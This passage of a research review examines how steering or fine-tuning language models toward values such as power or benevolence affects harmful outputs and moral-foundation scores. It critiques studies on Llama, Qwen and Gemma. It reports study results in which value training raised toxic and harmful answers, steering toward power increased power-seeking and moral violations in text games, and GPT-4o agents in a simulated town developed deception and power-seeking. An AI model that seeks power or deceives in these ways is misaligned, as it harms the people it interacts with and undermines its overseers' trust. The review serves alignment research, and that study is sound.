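rise in harm = direct effect of power + (fall in benevolence × harm per point of benevolence lost)

Suppose that steering a model toward power lowers its benevolence score by 10 points and produces six more harmful answers per 100 requests. A researcher then lowers benevolence by 10 points without raising power, and harmful answers rise by four per 100. Four of the original six would then come from the drop in benevolence and two from power itself. To check, she could steer toward power while holding benevolence at its original level, and harmful answers should rise by two per 100.

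### Llama-2 models with 154 value profiles

*Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of values and harm. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama-2 7B, a model from 2023, on each of 154 value profiles. Fourteen profiles were artificial. Ten of these gave one of Schwartz's values an importance of 6 and every other value 1, and four gave a 6 to all the values in one higher-order group. The other 140 profiles belonged to real people in the European Social Survey. For each artificial profile, the researchers chose the ten people whose values resembled it most closely.

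Each model learned to write arguments that fitted its profile, then to rate its agreement with statements about values. The training arguments came from a collection of about 8,000 on social issues. This training gave the models only roughly the intended values. On a 40-item value questionnaire afterwards, their scores typically missed the target profile by about 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.33 for models that received the profile in a prompt.

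Choi and colleagues first ran two standard safety tests. In one, the model completed 3,000 toxic sentence openings ten times each, and a classifier checked whether any of the ten completions was toxic. In the other, the model completed 17,700 sentences about people from disfavoured social groups, and a classifier counted the negative ones. For comparison, the researchers tested the original Llama-2 and copies trained on four collections of text unrelated to values.

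| Model | Openings with a toxic completion | Negative sentences about groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-2 | 17.0% | 7.6% |
| Trained on instructions (Alpaca) | 4.9% | 15.9% |
| Trained on instructions (Dolly) | 5.9% | 15.5% |
| Trained to correct grammar | 5.2% | 11.7% |
| Trained to summarise dialogue | 17.6% | 22.4% |
| Given a value profile in the prompt | 17.7% | 16.3% |
| Trained on a value profile (average of 154) | 30.9% | 18.5% |

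The models trained on value profiles were clearly the most toxic. The training text does not obviously explain this, because the classifier scored only five of the arguments above 50% for toxicity and none above 70%. Choi and colleagues conclude that the danger comes from the values themselves.

Other results in the table make that conclusion doubtful. Training on dialogue summaries, which teaches no particular values, made Llama-2 more negative about social groups than value training did. As the researchers acknowledge, fine-tuning can evidently weaken safety whatever its content. Models given a value profile in the prompt were hardly more toxic than the original, although their questionnaire scores were nearly as close to the target as the trained models' scores. The rise in toxicity may come from something else about the training, such as practice in arguing about contentious issues. Choi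 and colleagues could have tested this by training another copy of the model on the same arguments without selecting them for any profile.

The table also averages over all 154 models, so it does not show whether those that valued power were worse than those that valued benevolence.

The researchers repeated the test of negative sentences on two sizes of Gemma 3, a model family from 2025, using 56 of the profiles. Value training raised the share of negative sentences from 6.8% to 19.6% in the model with 1 billion parameters, but only from 16.8% to 18.0% in the one with 27 billion.

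### Which values went with which harms

To compare the values, Choi and colleagues gave the 154 Llama-2 models harmful instructions from two collections, one with 330 instructions in 11 categories and the other with 700 in 14. GPT-4o judged the answers. They then used regression to estimate how the share of harmful answers in each category changed with the importance of each value. The table lists the links they discuss.

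| Value | More harmful answers about | Fewer harmful answers about |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Hate speech, discrimination | Abuse, deception, physical violence, terrorism, privacy violation |
| Achievement | – | Hate speech, sexual content |
| Hedonism | Sexual content, child abuse, physical harm, political campaigning | – |
| Stimulation | Discrimination | Illegal activity |
| Self-direction | Sexual content | – |
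| Universalism | Deception, political campaigning | – |
| Benevolence | – | – |
| Tradition | – | – |
| Conformity | Political campaigning | – |
| Security | – | Financial advice |

In the table, achievement has links only with less harm, and power has more links with less harm than with more. Universalism has links only with more harm. These results don't fit the view that self-enhancement (power and achievement) is generally dangerous and that concern for others (universalism and benevolence) is generally protective.

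Choi and colleagues explain many of the links by comparing the models with people. Verbal attacks help a person assert dominance, so power is linked to hate speech. Hate speech could damage the reputation of a person who values achievement. People who value security commit less white-collar crime, which would fit the caution that models steered toward security show about dubious financial schemes. Hedonism is linked to delinquency and risky behaviour, and universalism to political activism, which can include illegal protest.

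These explanations are plausible, but some rely on the training text rather than psychology. The researchers cite evidence that people who value power are more violent, yet their models steered toward power gave fewer harmful answers about physical violence. They attribute this to the training arguments, in which people who cared about power often said that violence must be prevented. They trace the link between stimulation and fewer answers about illegal activity to a debate about entrapment in the same collection. They find the link between universalism and deception hard to explain, and suggest that the models may have treated deception as serving a greater good.

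An explanation that uses psychology for some results and the training text for others can fit almost any pattern. The links between power and violence or deception may therefore reflect this collection of arguments more than they reflect power itself. A developer who trained a model on different text might find the opposite.

Some of the links may also be due to chance. The table contains 20 links, but ten values and 25 categories give 250 coefficients, and about 12 of those would pass the usual 5% threshold even if values had no effect. The 154 models also form 14 clusters of similar profiles, so they are less varied than 154 distinct profiles would be.

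### Why the correlations do not separate the two routes

Because the researchers chose the profiles, their results are better evidence of cause and effect than a survey of existing models would be. But they set all ten values in each profile, so any low benevolence score in a power model was part of its target. The study therefore tests how whole profiles affect harm, not whether raising power lowers benevolence and thereby causes harm.

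The artificial profiles make the restraint route especially hard to see. Two of the 14 profiles are high in power and low in benevolence, but ten of the other 12 are also low in benevolence. Comparing the power models with the rest therefore mostly means comparing models that all have low benevolence, which would hide any harm they share.

These profiles do not follow the circle either. Across the 14 profiles, power has a correlation of −0.17 with benevolence, its opposite, and also with tradition and with stimulation. The real profiles should follow the circle better, but the researchers picked them because they resembled the artificial ones.

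The meaning of the power coefficient also depends on which values the regression included, but Choi and colleagues say only that they used ordinary least squares. If they entered power alone, its coefficient would include some of the effect of benevolence. If they entered all ten values together, it would estimate the direct effect of power, with benevolence held constant.

If benevolence restrained Llama-2 from harmful acts, the models that valued it should have given fewer harmful answers. The researchers single out no category where these models did, which is weak evidence against the idea that benevolence restrains Llama-2. A model with more safety training may have more restraint for steering to remove.

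### Telling a model to disregard a value

Choi and colleagues then tested whether suppressing a value makes answers safer. They chose three pairs of a value and a harm with strong positive links, and added a sentence asking the model to disregard the value "in this particular context". They compared this with a standard instruction to be helpful, respectful, honest and safe. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance with the harmful request). The scores for value-trained models are averages across the 11 models whose profiles emphasised that value.

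| Harm, and value to disregard | Model | No addition | Safety instruction | Disregard value | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, self-direction | Original | 4.31 | 3.95 | 3.96 | 3.81 |
| Sexual content, self-direction | Value-trained | 4.10 | 2.87 | 2.45 | 2.43 |
| Deception, universalism | Original | 3.51 | 3.34 | 3.39 | 3.09 |
| Deception, universalism | Value-trained | 3.43 | 2.91 | 2.69 | 2.54 |
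| Political campaigning, universalism | Original | 3.94 | 3.51 | 3.55 | 3.33 |
| Political campaigning, universalism | Value-trained | 3.50 | 2.87 | 2.65 | 2.30 |

Asking the value-trained models to disregard the value made their answers much safer, and worked slightly better than the safety instruction. This supports the idea that the value contributed to the harm. But the same request also made answers safer in the original Llama-2, which had not been trained on the value. The value-trained models also responded more strongly than the original to the safety instruction, so they may have been more responsive to added instructions in general. The researchers did not report a control in which the models were asked to disregard an unrelated value, such as tradition.

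The first column of scores also counts against the claim that value training makes a model more harmful. Without any addition, the original Llama-2 scored higher than the value-trained models in all three categories, even though those models emphasised the values most strongly linked to those harms. Value training therefore did not make Llama-2 less safe on direct requests for harmful content, but the original model already complied so often that there was little room for it to become less safe.

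The researchers also tried the method on unmodified versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. The request to disregard a value lowered the harm score in all nine combinations of model and category, though one of the drops was not statistically significant. The safety instruction worked better in seven of the nine. The researchers didn't ask a model to disregard power or achievement in any of these tests, so the results don't show whether a developer could make the negotiator model safer this way.

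### Predicting a model's safety from its values

Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, tested whether a model's safety can be estimated from its value profile, using 17 language models. They used one model to extract short statements of what matters to the writer of a free text. A second model, which they fine-tuned for the task, classified each statement as supporting or opposing a value. The score for that value is the average over all the statements.

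The method scored the values in each model's answers to 100 prompts from a safety benchmark, and a simple classifier trained on those scores predicted which models were safer with 85.6% accuracy. Accuracy was 67.8% with scores from ValueBench's questions and 56.7% with scores from ordinary questionnaires. We can therefore learn little about how safe a model is from its questionnaire score for power.

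The cultural dimensions of the psychologist Geert Hofstede predicted safety better than Schwartz's values did. Models tended to be safer if they scored higher on long-term orientation, which favours perseverance over quick results, and less safe if they scored higher on what Hofstede calls masculinity, a preference for competition and success over cooperation and care. Hofstede's contrast between success and care resembles Schwartz's contrast between self-enhancement and self-transcendence, so the masculinity result gives the circle's prediction some indirect support.

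The high accuracy partly reflects the choice of prompts. Ye and colleagues took the prompts and the safety scores from the same benchmark. Refusing a dangerous request looks like concern for other people's welfare, and it also earns a high safety score. The value scores may therefore largely record refusals. With only 17 models, the accuracy also varied a lot depending on which ones the researchers used for training. Because the researchers didn't steer the models, the study can't show that making a model more competitive would make it less safe.

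### Raising power and raising benevolence in the same games

Han and colleagues ran the best test of steering in both directions, using their vectors for power and benevolence on Qwen2.5-7B in the MACHIAVELLI text adventures. They compared these vectors with directions that other researchers had found for altruism and forgiveness. The table shows changes as percentages of the unsteered model's score.

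| Vector | Power-seeking | Moral violations | Cosine with altruism | Cosine with forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power, from prompted answers | +11.3% | +12.3% | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Power, from unprompted answers | +6.6% | +9.0% | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Benevolence, from prompted answers | −3.1% | −7.5% | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Benevolence, from unprompted answers | −3.2% | −9.8% | 0.31 | 0.37 |

Steering toward power increased both power-seeking and violations, and steering toward benevolence reduced both, as the circle predicts. This is the clearest evidence that the opposition between the two values extends to behaviour. Damage from steering is unlikely to explain changes in opposite directions. The obedience that comes with vectors from prompted answers doesn't explain them either, since vectors from unprompted answers had effects in the same directions.

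Raising benevolence reduced power-seeking by only about 3%, while raising power increased it two to four times as much. The model may have had little room to become more benevolent, since Han and colleagues found that values with high scores before steering generally rose less. Raising benevolence reduced violations two to three times as much as it reduced power-seeking, so a more benevolent player seems to keep seeking power but harm others less in doing so.

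The cosines hint that steering toward power causes violations directly, rather than mainly by making the model less kind. The power vector from prompted answers points slightly toward altruism and forgiveness, yet it caused more violations than the power vector that points most strongly away from them. Obedience may also contribute, since the game's instructions tell the player to score points. The evidence is weak because the altruism and forgiveness directions also come from prompted answers, which would make any vector from prompted answers look more similar to them.

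### Lowering power while other values stay in place

*From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (Nie, Mai and colleagues, 2025) comes close to the check described earlier. Its survey training aimed to keep benevolence at its usual level, so any change in harm should come mostly by the direct route rather than through a change in benevolence.

| Change in violations on MACHIAVELLI | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Falcon3 7B |
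|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement lowered | −4.95 | −0.54 | −1.43 |
| Power lowered | −2.12 | +3.26 | −3.25 |

Lowering achievement reduced violations in all three models, but, as with power-seeking in these games, the models may have just pursued fewer goals. That explanation fits Qwen3 with lowered power less well, because it committed fewer violations while its game score rose by 6.64. However, Llama committed more violations after the same training. Achievement therefore plausibly affects harm directly, but the effect of power is too inconsistent to rely on, perhaps because the training statements described mostly legitimate influence.

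### Communities of agents and selfish personalities

One agent's loss of benevolence can affect the others in a community of models. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed 25 GPT-4o agents in a simulated town with three factories. Each day, every agent chose a workplace, received a share of its output and used up some resources to stay alive. Agents could also send messages, give resources away or attack one another. The researchers prompted the agents to hold or reject one of Schwartz's 10 values and tracked the population size.

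The population quickly collapsed when all the agents rejected benevolence, but when they all emphasised power it stayed low without collapsing in the same way. The outcome changed abruptly once about a quarter of the agents rejected benevolence, whereas about three quarters had to emphasise power to produce an abrupt change.

The community prompted to emphasise power developed differently from the one with benevolence removed. This suggests that the prompt for power left some benevolence in place, though the two prompts may also have differed in strength. Zhang and colleagues report that deception and power-seeking emerged in some of their communities. But population size is a rough measure of harm. Removing security also caused a collapse, and emphasising stimulation also kept the population low, so these outcomes aren't specific to the conflict between power and benevolence.

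Steering can increase some harmful behaviours without increasing others. In *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026), researchers steered a model with internal features related to the "dark triad" personality traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy). The model became more exploitative, grandiose and aggressive, but no more willing to deceive. It still gave the lowest possible rating to letting a colleague take the blame and to hiding a car's defect from a buyer. It also did not become more deceptive in a separate game in which one player sends messages to another.

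The steered model became more willing to endorse harm that benefited it. Its answers to five dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others did not change. A general loss of restraint should have affected those dilemmas and the questions about deception too, so the pattern fits the direct route better. Dark triad traits differ from valuing power, but the result shows that a single score for harmful behaviour can hide large differences between kinds of harm.

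### Self-enhancement in a recent coding agent

Most of this evidence comes from models released in 2024 or earlier, but Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) tested the newer Claude Opus 5 in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*. They put a short statement of self-enhancement or self-transcendence values in the instructions of agents that repeatedly improved a program. They did ten runs with each statement on each of six tasks, including packing circles into a square, matching product records and playing the puzzle game 2048.

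Across the six tasks, a run with self-enhancement values outscored one with self-transcendence values about 62% of the time, counting ties as half. Most of the difference came from the game 2048, where runs with self-enhancement values scored higher 96% of the time. Agents with self-transcendence values also scored slightly lower overall than agents with no values, but the difference was barely statistically significant.

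Value statements can therefore still change how a recent model works, and a developer who adds self-transcendence values as a safeguard may lose some performance. But packing circles more tightly harms nobody, so the scores can't show whether self-enhancement made the agents less considerate. Liang and colleagues also restored a set of safety rules at the start of every session. To test the value circle's prediction on a model like this, researchers would need tasks in which an agent can raise its own score by making someone else worse off, and a measure of the agent's benevolence in the same runs.

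## Spillover among moral foundations

Researchers also steer models using moral foundations theory, which describes the concerns behind people's moral judgments. It doesn't arrange these concerns in a circle, as Schwartz's theory does with values, so it makes a weaker prediction about spillover.

### The foundations and their two groups

Moral foundations theory holds that moral judgment rests on several distinct intuitions. In 2011, the psychologist Jesse Graham and colleagues introduced a questionnaire that measures five of them: care (protecting the vulnerable), fairness (sustaining cooperation), loyalty to one's group, authority (respect for hierarchy) and purity (avoiding physical or spiritual degradation). The theory classes care and fairness as individualizing foundations, which protect individual people, and loyalty, authority and purity as binding foundations, which hold groups together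 (Andersen and Dichas, 2026, *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*).

In 2023, Mohammad Atari and colleagues split fairness into equality and proportionality (rewarding people according to their contribution). In *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, Aksoy (2024) gave their revised 36-item questionnaire to four models in eight languages.

Researchers disagree about where proportionality belongs. Abootorabi and colleagues classify it as a binding foundation, while *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) averages it with equality to get a single fairness score. If steering toward equality also raised proportionality, this would count as spillover between groups of foundations under Abootorabi's classification, but would not count as spillover if the two were combined into one fairness score.

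If the two groups exist in a language model, steering toward care should raise equality more than loyalty. The theory doesn't predict that loyalty will fall, because it doesn't define any foundations as opposites. As *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (2026) notes, a person who endorses the binding foundations may endorse the individualizing ones too. Loyalty could rise or fall by two points without contradicting the theory, as long as equality rose more. This makes the theory harder to refute than the circle, so results that agree with it are weaker evidence.

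The two clusters of foundations may not hold in every society either. According to Yu and colleagues, Atari's team found that relations between the foundations vary considerably across cultures, and that the foundations often form one connected network instead of two clusters.

### How the foundations correlate in people

Andersen and Dichas compare models with 1,282 Norwegians who answered the older questionnaire, which has six items for each of the five foundations. In the original scores, every pair of foundations correlates positively, but pairs within the same group correlate more strongly. The published correlations and standard deviations are enough to calculate the correlations between centred scores.

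| Pairs of foundations | Original scores | Centred scores |
|---|---|---|
| Care and fairness | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| Two binding foundations | 0.64 to 0.67 | −0.04 to 0.15 |
| One from each group | 0.08 to 0.37 | −0.60 to −0.44 |

Centring makes the two groups look like opposites. The negative correlations are stronger than the −0.25 that centring alone would produce among five unrelated scores, but they still describe relative priorities. Norwegians who score higher than others on loyalty also tend to score slightly higher on care, though some of this may come from people who give high ratings to everything.

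If a steered model follows the human pattern, its raw scores should therefore rise clearly within the target foundation's group and change little or rise slightly outside it. In centred scores, the other group will probably appear to fall.

### Whether steering vectors form the two groups

Abootorabi and colleagues repeated their test of steering vectors with the six revised foundations. They built 1,200 items, 200 per foundation, from Reddit posts that at least three trained annotators had all assigned to the same single foundation. Using single-foundation posts avoids a weakness of their Schwartz collection, in which many arguments express several values.

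The six foundations form 15 pairs. Seven are within a group (care with equality, and six binding pairs), and eight are across groups. The researchers measured

separation = average cosine within groups − average cosine across groups

| Vectors | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| CAA | 0.097 | 0.104 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.093 | 0.091 |
| SAS | 0.089 | 0.092 |
| ODESteer | 0.050 | 0.038 |
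| OPT | 0.011 | 0.027 |
| BiPO | −0.029 | 0.023 |
| COLD-Steer | −0.006 | −0.028 |
| Unsteered activations | 0.001 | 0.002 |

The activation-based methods, the first four in the table, again scored higher than the output-based ones. But a separation of 0.10 is modest, and a single pair of foundations could produce it. If all pairs had the same cosine except loyalty and authority, whose cosine was 0.7 higher, the separation would be exactly 0.10, even though care and equality would be no closer to each other than to purity.

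A permutation test on a single model can't reach the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. There are only 15 ways to choose which two of the six foundations are individualizing, so even if the true grouping fits best, the p-value is 1/15, or about 0.07. The researchers report no p-value for the separation.

The near-zero scores for unsteered activations also do not rule out some grouping among the moral foundations. On Qwen, a similar separation score for Schwartz's values was only 0.0009, even though their unsteered activations partly matched the circle. This can happen if the activations for all the values point in almost the same direction, so that their cosines differ only slightly.

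Yu and colleagues found a different arrangement in 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They measured how well each model's activations separate Reddit posts about one foundation from posts about another. Loyalty and authority were close in all 14 models. But fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12, and purity was far from the other foundations in 12. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the distance between loyalty and authority was 0.07, compared with 0.82 between purity and authority.

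This doesn't match the theory's two groups, and makes it more plausible that the separation in Abootorabi's test comes largely from loyalty and authority, although the two studies used different measures and treated fairness differently. Abootorabi's group didn't test how steering models toward one foundation changed their choices on the others, so its results cover only the directions of the vectors.

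### Prompts for one foundation or one group

In an early prompting study, *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Abdulhai, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) searched for the prompts that most raised each foundation in GPT-3. "You believe in traditional roles" raised authority the most. They suggest that authority and purity may be correlated in GPT-3's answers, as may care and fairness, which would fit the two groups. The prompts themselves could explain some of this, since traditional roles often involve sexual and religious morality as well as hierarchy.

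The researchers then used the prompts in a task where the model decided how much to donate. GPT-3 gave about $108 on average with the prompt that maximised fairness, which said that rich and poor should be treated with equity. It gave about $88 with the prompt that maximised care, "You do not like to cause harm", and the amounts varied widely. The fairness prompt increased donations more than the care prompt did, even though donating might seem to be an act of care, so the task can't isolate one foundation.

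Andersen and Dichas prompted newer models with a persona for each group. They measured the effect by adding the difference in binding scores between the two personas to the matching difference in individualizing scores. On scales from 6 to 36, the total was 32.6 points for Gemma 4 E4B, 21.9 for Qwen3-14B and 20.0 for Qwen3-8B. The other three models failed an attention check, and two of them hardly responded to the personas.

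These large shifts don't show that raising one group of foundations lowers the other, because each prompt instructs the model to rank one group above the other. The individualizing persona always puts the individual ahead of rules and group interests, and the binding persona puts the community ahead of individual wishes. The total also compares the two personas with each other, so it doesn't show how far either moved the model from its usual answers.

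### Steering vectors for single foundations

Yu and colleagues steered all 14 models toward each of five foundations. They built the steering vectors from roughly 200 short scenes per foundation, most of which a language model wrote in the style of an existing set. In one scene about care, a woman comments on how fat another woman looks in her jeans. The researchers averaged the activations for these scenes and subtracted the average for scenes in which someone merely breaks a social convention. They then added or subtracted the resulting vector at up to a fifth of the activations' usual size, and gave the models the revised questionnaire.

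In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the target foundation's score rose when the researchers added the vector and fell when they subtracted it, in nearly a straight line. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they tried every layer of each model and kept the one with the steepest rise among those that gave a good straight line. Small changes to activations often have roughly proportional effects, so at least one of the dozens of layers would often give a good straight line.

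They report only the targeted foundation's score, which is the larger problem for measuring spillover. A vector for care that raised the scores for all five foundations equally would pass the same test. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models they checked, which makes serious damage unlikely but doesn't show that each vector changed only its target.

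Andersen and Dichas seem to be the only researchers to report scores for the other foundations after steering toward one. They took the difference between a model's activations on a sentence about loyalty and one about betrayal, then added or subtracted five times that difference. They also built vectors for the two groups. The table gives Gemma 4's usual scores, followed by the changes after steering.

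| Condition | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered score | 34.7 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.7 |
| Loyalty vector added | −7.7 | −7.8 | +5.7 | +8.4 | +5.9 |
| Loyalty vector subtracted | −4.8 | −5.0 | +1.0 | +3.3 | +1.6 |
| Individualizing vector added | −6.1 | −1.8 | +6.5 | +8.4 | +6.9 |
| Binding vector added | −17.6 | −11.8 | −2.1 | −0.6 | −1.5 |

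Adding and subtracting the loyalty vector changed all five scores in the same directions, although subtracting it should push the model toward betrayal. All three binding foundations rose, while care and fairness fell. Adding the vector raised authority even more than loyalty. The individualizing vector also changed the scores in these directions, although it should have raised care and fairness. The apparently strong spillover between the groups may therefore not be specific to loyalty. The binding vector lowered every foundation, including the three it should have raised.

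A better explanation is that strong steering disrupted Gemma's answers and flattened its profile. Gemma's usual scores for care and fairness were close to the maximum of 36, so they had far more room to fall than to rise. Andersen and Dichas reach a similar conclusion. They saw more extreme flattening in the two Qwen3 models they steered, where all five scores were within 0.13 points of one another after they added the loyalty vector.

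The Gemma results may still include a small effect of loyalty. Taking half the difference between adding and subtracting the vector removes any change that both have in common. After this correction, each binding foundation rises by about 2.2 to 2.5 points, while care and fairness fall by about 1.4. This fits the two groups, but the same pattern could appear if adding the vector disrupted Gemma more than subtracting it did. Andersen and Dichas used only one pair of sentences and one layer, and chose the steering strength using a different model, so a better vector might work more selectively.

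Fine-tuning can also even out a model's scores across the moral foundations without targeting any of them. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on insecure code. In most of them, the lower-scoring foundations rose toward the top of the scale, most clearly in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. If the training text had been about loyalty, the rise in authority and purity would have looked like spillover within the binding group.

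### Whether a political persona explains the shifts

A model steered toward loyalty might answer as a conservative would. In the United States, liberals score higher on care and fairness, and conservatives score higher on the three binding foundations, as *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) summarises. A conservative persona would therefore raise all three binding foundations and lower care and fairness, whichever binding foundation the researcher steered toward. The Norwegian correlations suggest a different result, with care staying the same or rising slightly as loyalty rises.

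The flattening is a better explanation of Gemma's answers with the loyalty vector added than a shift toward conservatism, although the answers look like a conservative's. Yu and colleagues ran a more useful test, in which they steered each model with its average activations for care minus those for authority, so the vector pushes toward care and away from authority. They then measured Schwartz's values with a 21-item questionnaire and asked the model to place its political views on a scale from very liberal to very conservative.

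In eight of the 14 models, universalism and benevolence rose while tradition and conformity fell, as the researchers had predicted. But political self-placement became more liberal in only four of those eight. In the other four, all from the Llama family, it hardly changed or moved slightly toward the conservative end. It did not become more liberal in any of the remaining six models. A liberal persona could explain the results for the three base versions of Qwen2.5, where political views and values shifted together, but it fits the Llama results less well.

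But one question about politics is a poor test of a persona. In the three instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, the answer didn't change, perhaps because training had taught them a fixed reply. The shifts in values were also small. At the strongest setting, universalism rose by about 0.07 points in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.18 in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers centred these scores, so the falls in tradition and conformity may be only relative.

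### The missing experiment

No study described here provides a transfer matrix for moral foundations. A matrix of raw changes in the six revised foundations would have 30 spillover entries, 14 within groups and 16 across them. If the groups exist in the model, the within-group entries should have a higher average than the across-group entries, both for care and equality and for the binding foundations.

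Some of this would take little new work because Yu and colleagues have released their code and data. Others could repeat their steering runs and score the foundations that the paper leaves out. To control for flattening, they should steer in both directions, add random vectors and use questions on which scores have room to rise. The scenes about social conventions would be a suitable control text for fine-tuning.

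To test the political explanation, the researcher would add two rows to the matrix, one for a prompt that tells the model to answer as a liberal and one for a prompt that tells it to answer as a conservative. Neither prompt would mention a moral concern. If steering toward loyalty only makes the model adopt a conservative persona, the rows for loyalty, authority and purity should all be roughly scaled copies of the conservative row. If steering toward loyalty raises authority and purity but doesn't change care, a political persona is an unlikely cause.

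The experiment would also need several models from different families, because the true grouping can't reach the usual 5% significance level in one model. The probability that it would fit best in two independent models by chance is one in 225. Models trained on much the same text are not fully independent, so that figure would overstate the evidence.

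## Whether circular spillover shows coherent values or a risk for editing

Even a complete transfer matrix would not show why the values shift together. Suppose that steering a model toward power raises achievement and lowers benevolence, as the circle predicts. The model may have a coherent system of values that shift together as a person's do. Or it may have learned how people write about values, so that steering selects a familiar kind of speaker. Under either explanation, editing one value risks changing others that the developer never checked, and she may care more about that risk than about which explanation is right.

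### The case for coherence

If a model's values are organised, a short test can reveal a lot about it. On an equally spaced circle, any change in the model's values amounts to moving a point on a plane, so the change in value B is

change in B = *x* cos *θ*(B) + *y* sin *θ*(B)

where *x* and *y* are the distances the point has moved in two perpendicular directions. Dominance and tradition are a quarter of the circle apart, so a researcher who measures the changes in those two values knows *x* and *y* and can calculate the changes in the other 18. If the values were independent, she would have to measure all 20.

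Abootorabi and colleagues come closest to this view of the circle. They treat circular spillover as a sign that a steering vector captures what a value means, and expect reliable interventions to strengthen related values and weaken conflicting ones. They also suggest that steering values might give developers more control than steering surface behaviour. For example, making a model more polite might also make it less honest or more conformist.

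The best-known argument that models have coherent preferences comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which the model would prefer. They then looked for a utility, or numerical worth, for each outcome that would reproduce the choices. Each outcome has an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*², and

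P(model prefers A to B) = Φ((*μ*(A) − *μ*(B)) / √(*σ*²(A) + *σ*²(B)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 as A's advantage grows. A good fit means that a single ranking explains the choices. A model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no such ranking. Random choices would produce a cycle like this in a quarter of all triples, but in the largest models the rate was below 1%. The largest models also named their highest-utility option in more than 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have value systems that go beyond parroting their training data.

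These preferences were only stated. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then perform the one they chose. More capable models again had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. But Wang and colleagues mention a concurrent study by Yamin and colleagues that found only moderate coherence in revealed preferences.

Coherence in this sense means that a model's utility function ranks outcomes consistently at one moment, whereas the circle predicts which priorities change together. A model could rank every outcome without contradiction and still be just as benevolent after someone steers it toward power. These studies are therefore much stronger evidence that models have consistent preferences than that their values are organised like a person's.

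The preferences may also have little influence on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) reproduced the coherent rankings in seven models, predicting 94% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model's text won. Judges who didn't know the outcome preferred the text written for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The judges could detect better work, because texts written with a plea for effort in the prompt won 76.8% of comparisons, and texts written when the prompt called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" won 61.2%.

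This is good evidence against assuming that a coherent ranking motivates a model. It bears less directly on steering, which doesn't offer the model a reward. But it suggests that telling a model what kind of writer it is affects its work more than offering it something that ranks high in its stated preferences.

Ye and colleagues, who derived five value factors from models' own writing, report that consistency may have a practical benefit. Each model's value profile on ordinary prompts correlated with its profile on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers (0.87 on average), and models with more consistent profiles tended to have higher safety scores (a correlation of 0.73). However, the harmful prompts and the safety scores came from the same benchmark, so a model that is cautious everywhere would score well on both consistency and safety.

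### The case for learned association

People's writing is fairly consistent. Someone who boasts in one paragraph about controlling her staff is unlikely to praise gentleness in the next, so a model predicts text better if it infers what kind of person is writing. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. On this definition, a person can write formally at work and casually to friends but must have consistent values. The pseudonymous writer janus, the philosopher David Chalmers, and Marks and colleagues have proposed that training on text teaches models to simulate such personas.

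Circular spillover would occur even if the model had no value system of its own. Schwartz's circle summarises which values tend to go together across people, and the model has learned from text that people wrote. A steering vector for power would make the model write more like people who express power, who also tend to express more achievement and less benevolence.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah developed the idea into their persona selection model. As *R²A* (2026) summarises it, training on text lets a model simulate many personas, and later training and the conversation together determine which one it expresses. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that in several models, the main dimension along which characters differ closely matches the contrast between the usual chatbot character and the rest. None of these works discusses Schwartz's circle, so applying their account to spillover is an inference.

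Mazeika and colleagues' results are compatible with this account. They found that larger models have more similar utilities and suspect that overlapping training data is the cause. Models that had learned the same kinds of speaker from the same text would also become more alike.

Learned association also doesn't imply that a model's values are unstable. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) treats a model as coherent if the values it expresses change with its assigned persona but not with an irrelevant conversation topic. A model that plays its roles consistently meets this standard, and a chatbot that always plays the same character would be as predictable as one with values of its own.

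The two explanations imply different results when the model's character changes. Suppose a researcher steers a model toward achievement while it writes first as a nurse and then as a currency trader. If the spillover comes from one underlying value system, benevolence should fall by about the same amount in both roles, unless a score starts too near the bottom of the scale to fall that far. If it comes from the kinds of speakers the model learned from its training text, benevolence should fall less for the nurse, because ambitious nurses in that text presumably still care about their patients.

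What a model learns about people can also be inconsistent in its details. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various items. The difference between two prices should equal what the person would pay to swap one item for the other, but no single utility function reproduced the models' answers. A model may therefore capture which values go together in people but be unreliable about how strongly they do.

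### Why the risk exists either way

Chen and Shen make the case for risk most directly. They count any unintended joint movement of values as a tax, even if the developer would welcome it, because it means she has lost precision. Testing only the target value would miss this movement. In the negotiator example, the power score could rise as planned whether or not the model had also become less benevolent. Chen and Shen also claim to have recovered Schwartz's circle, which brings them close to the coherence view.

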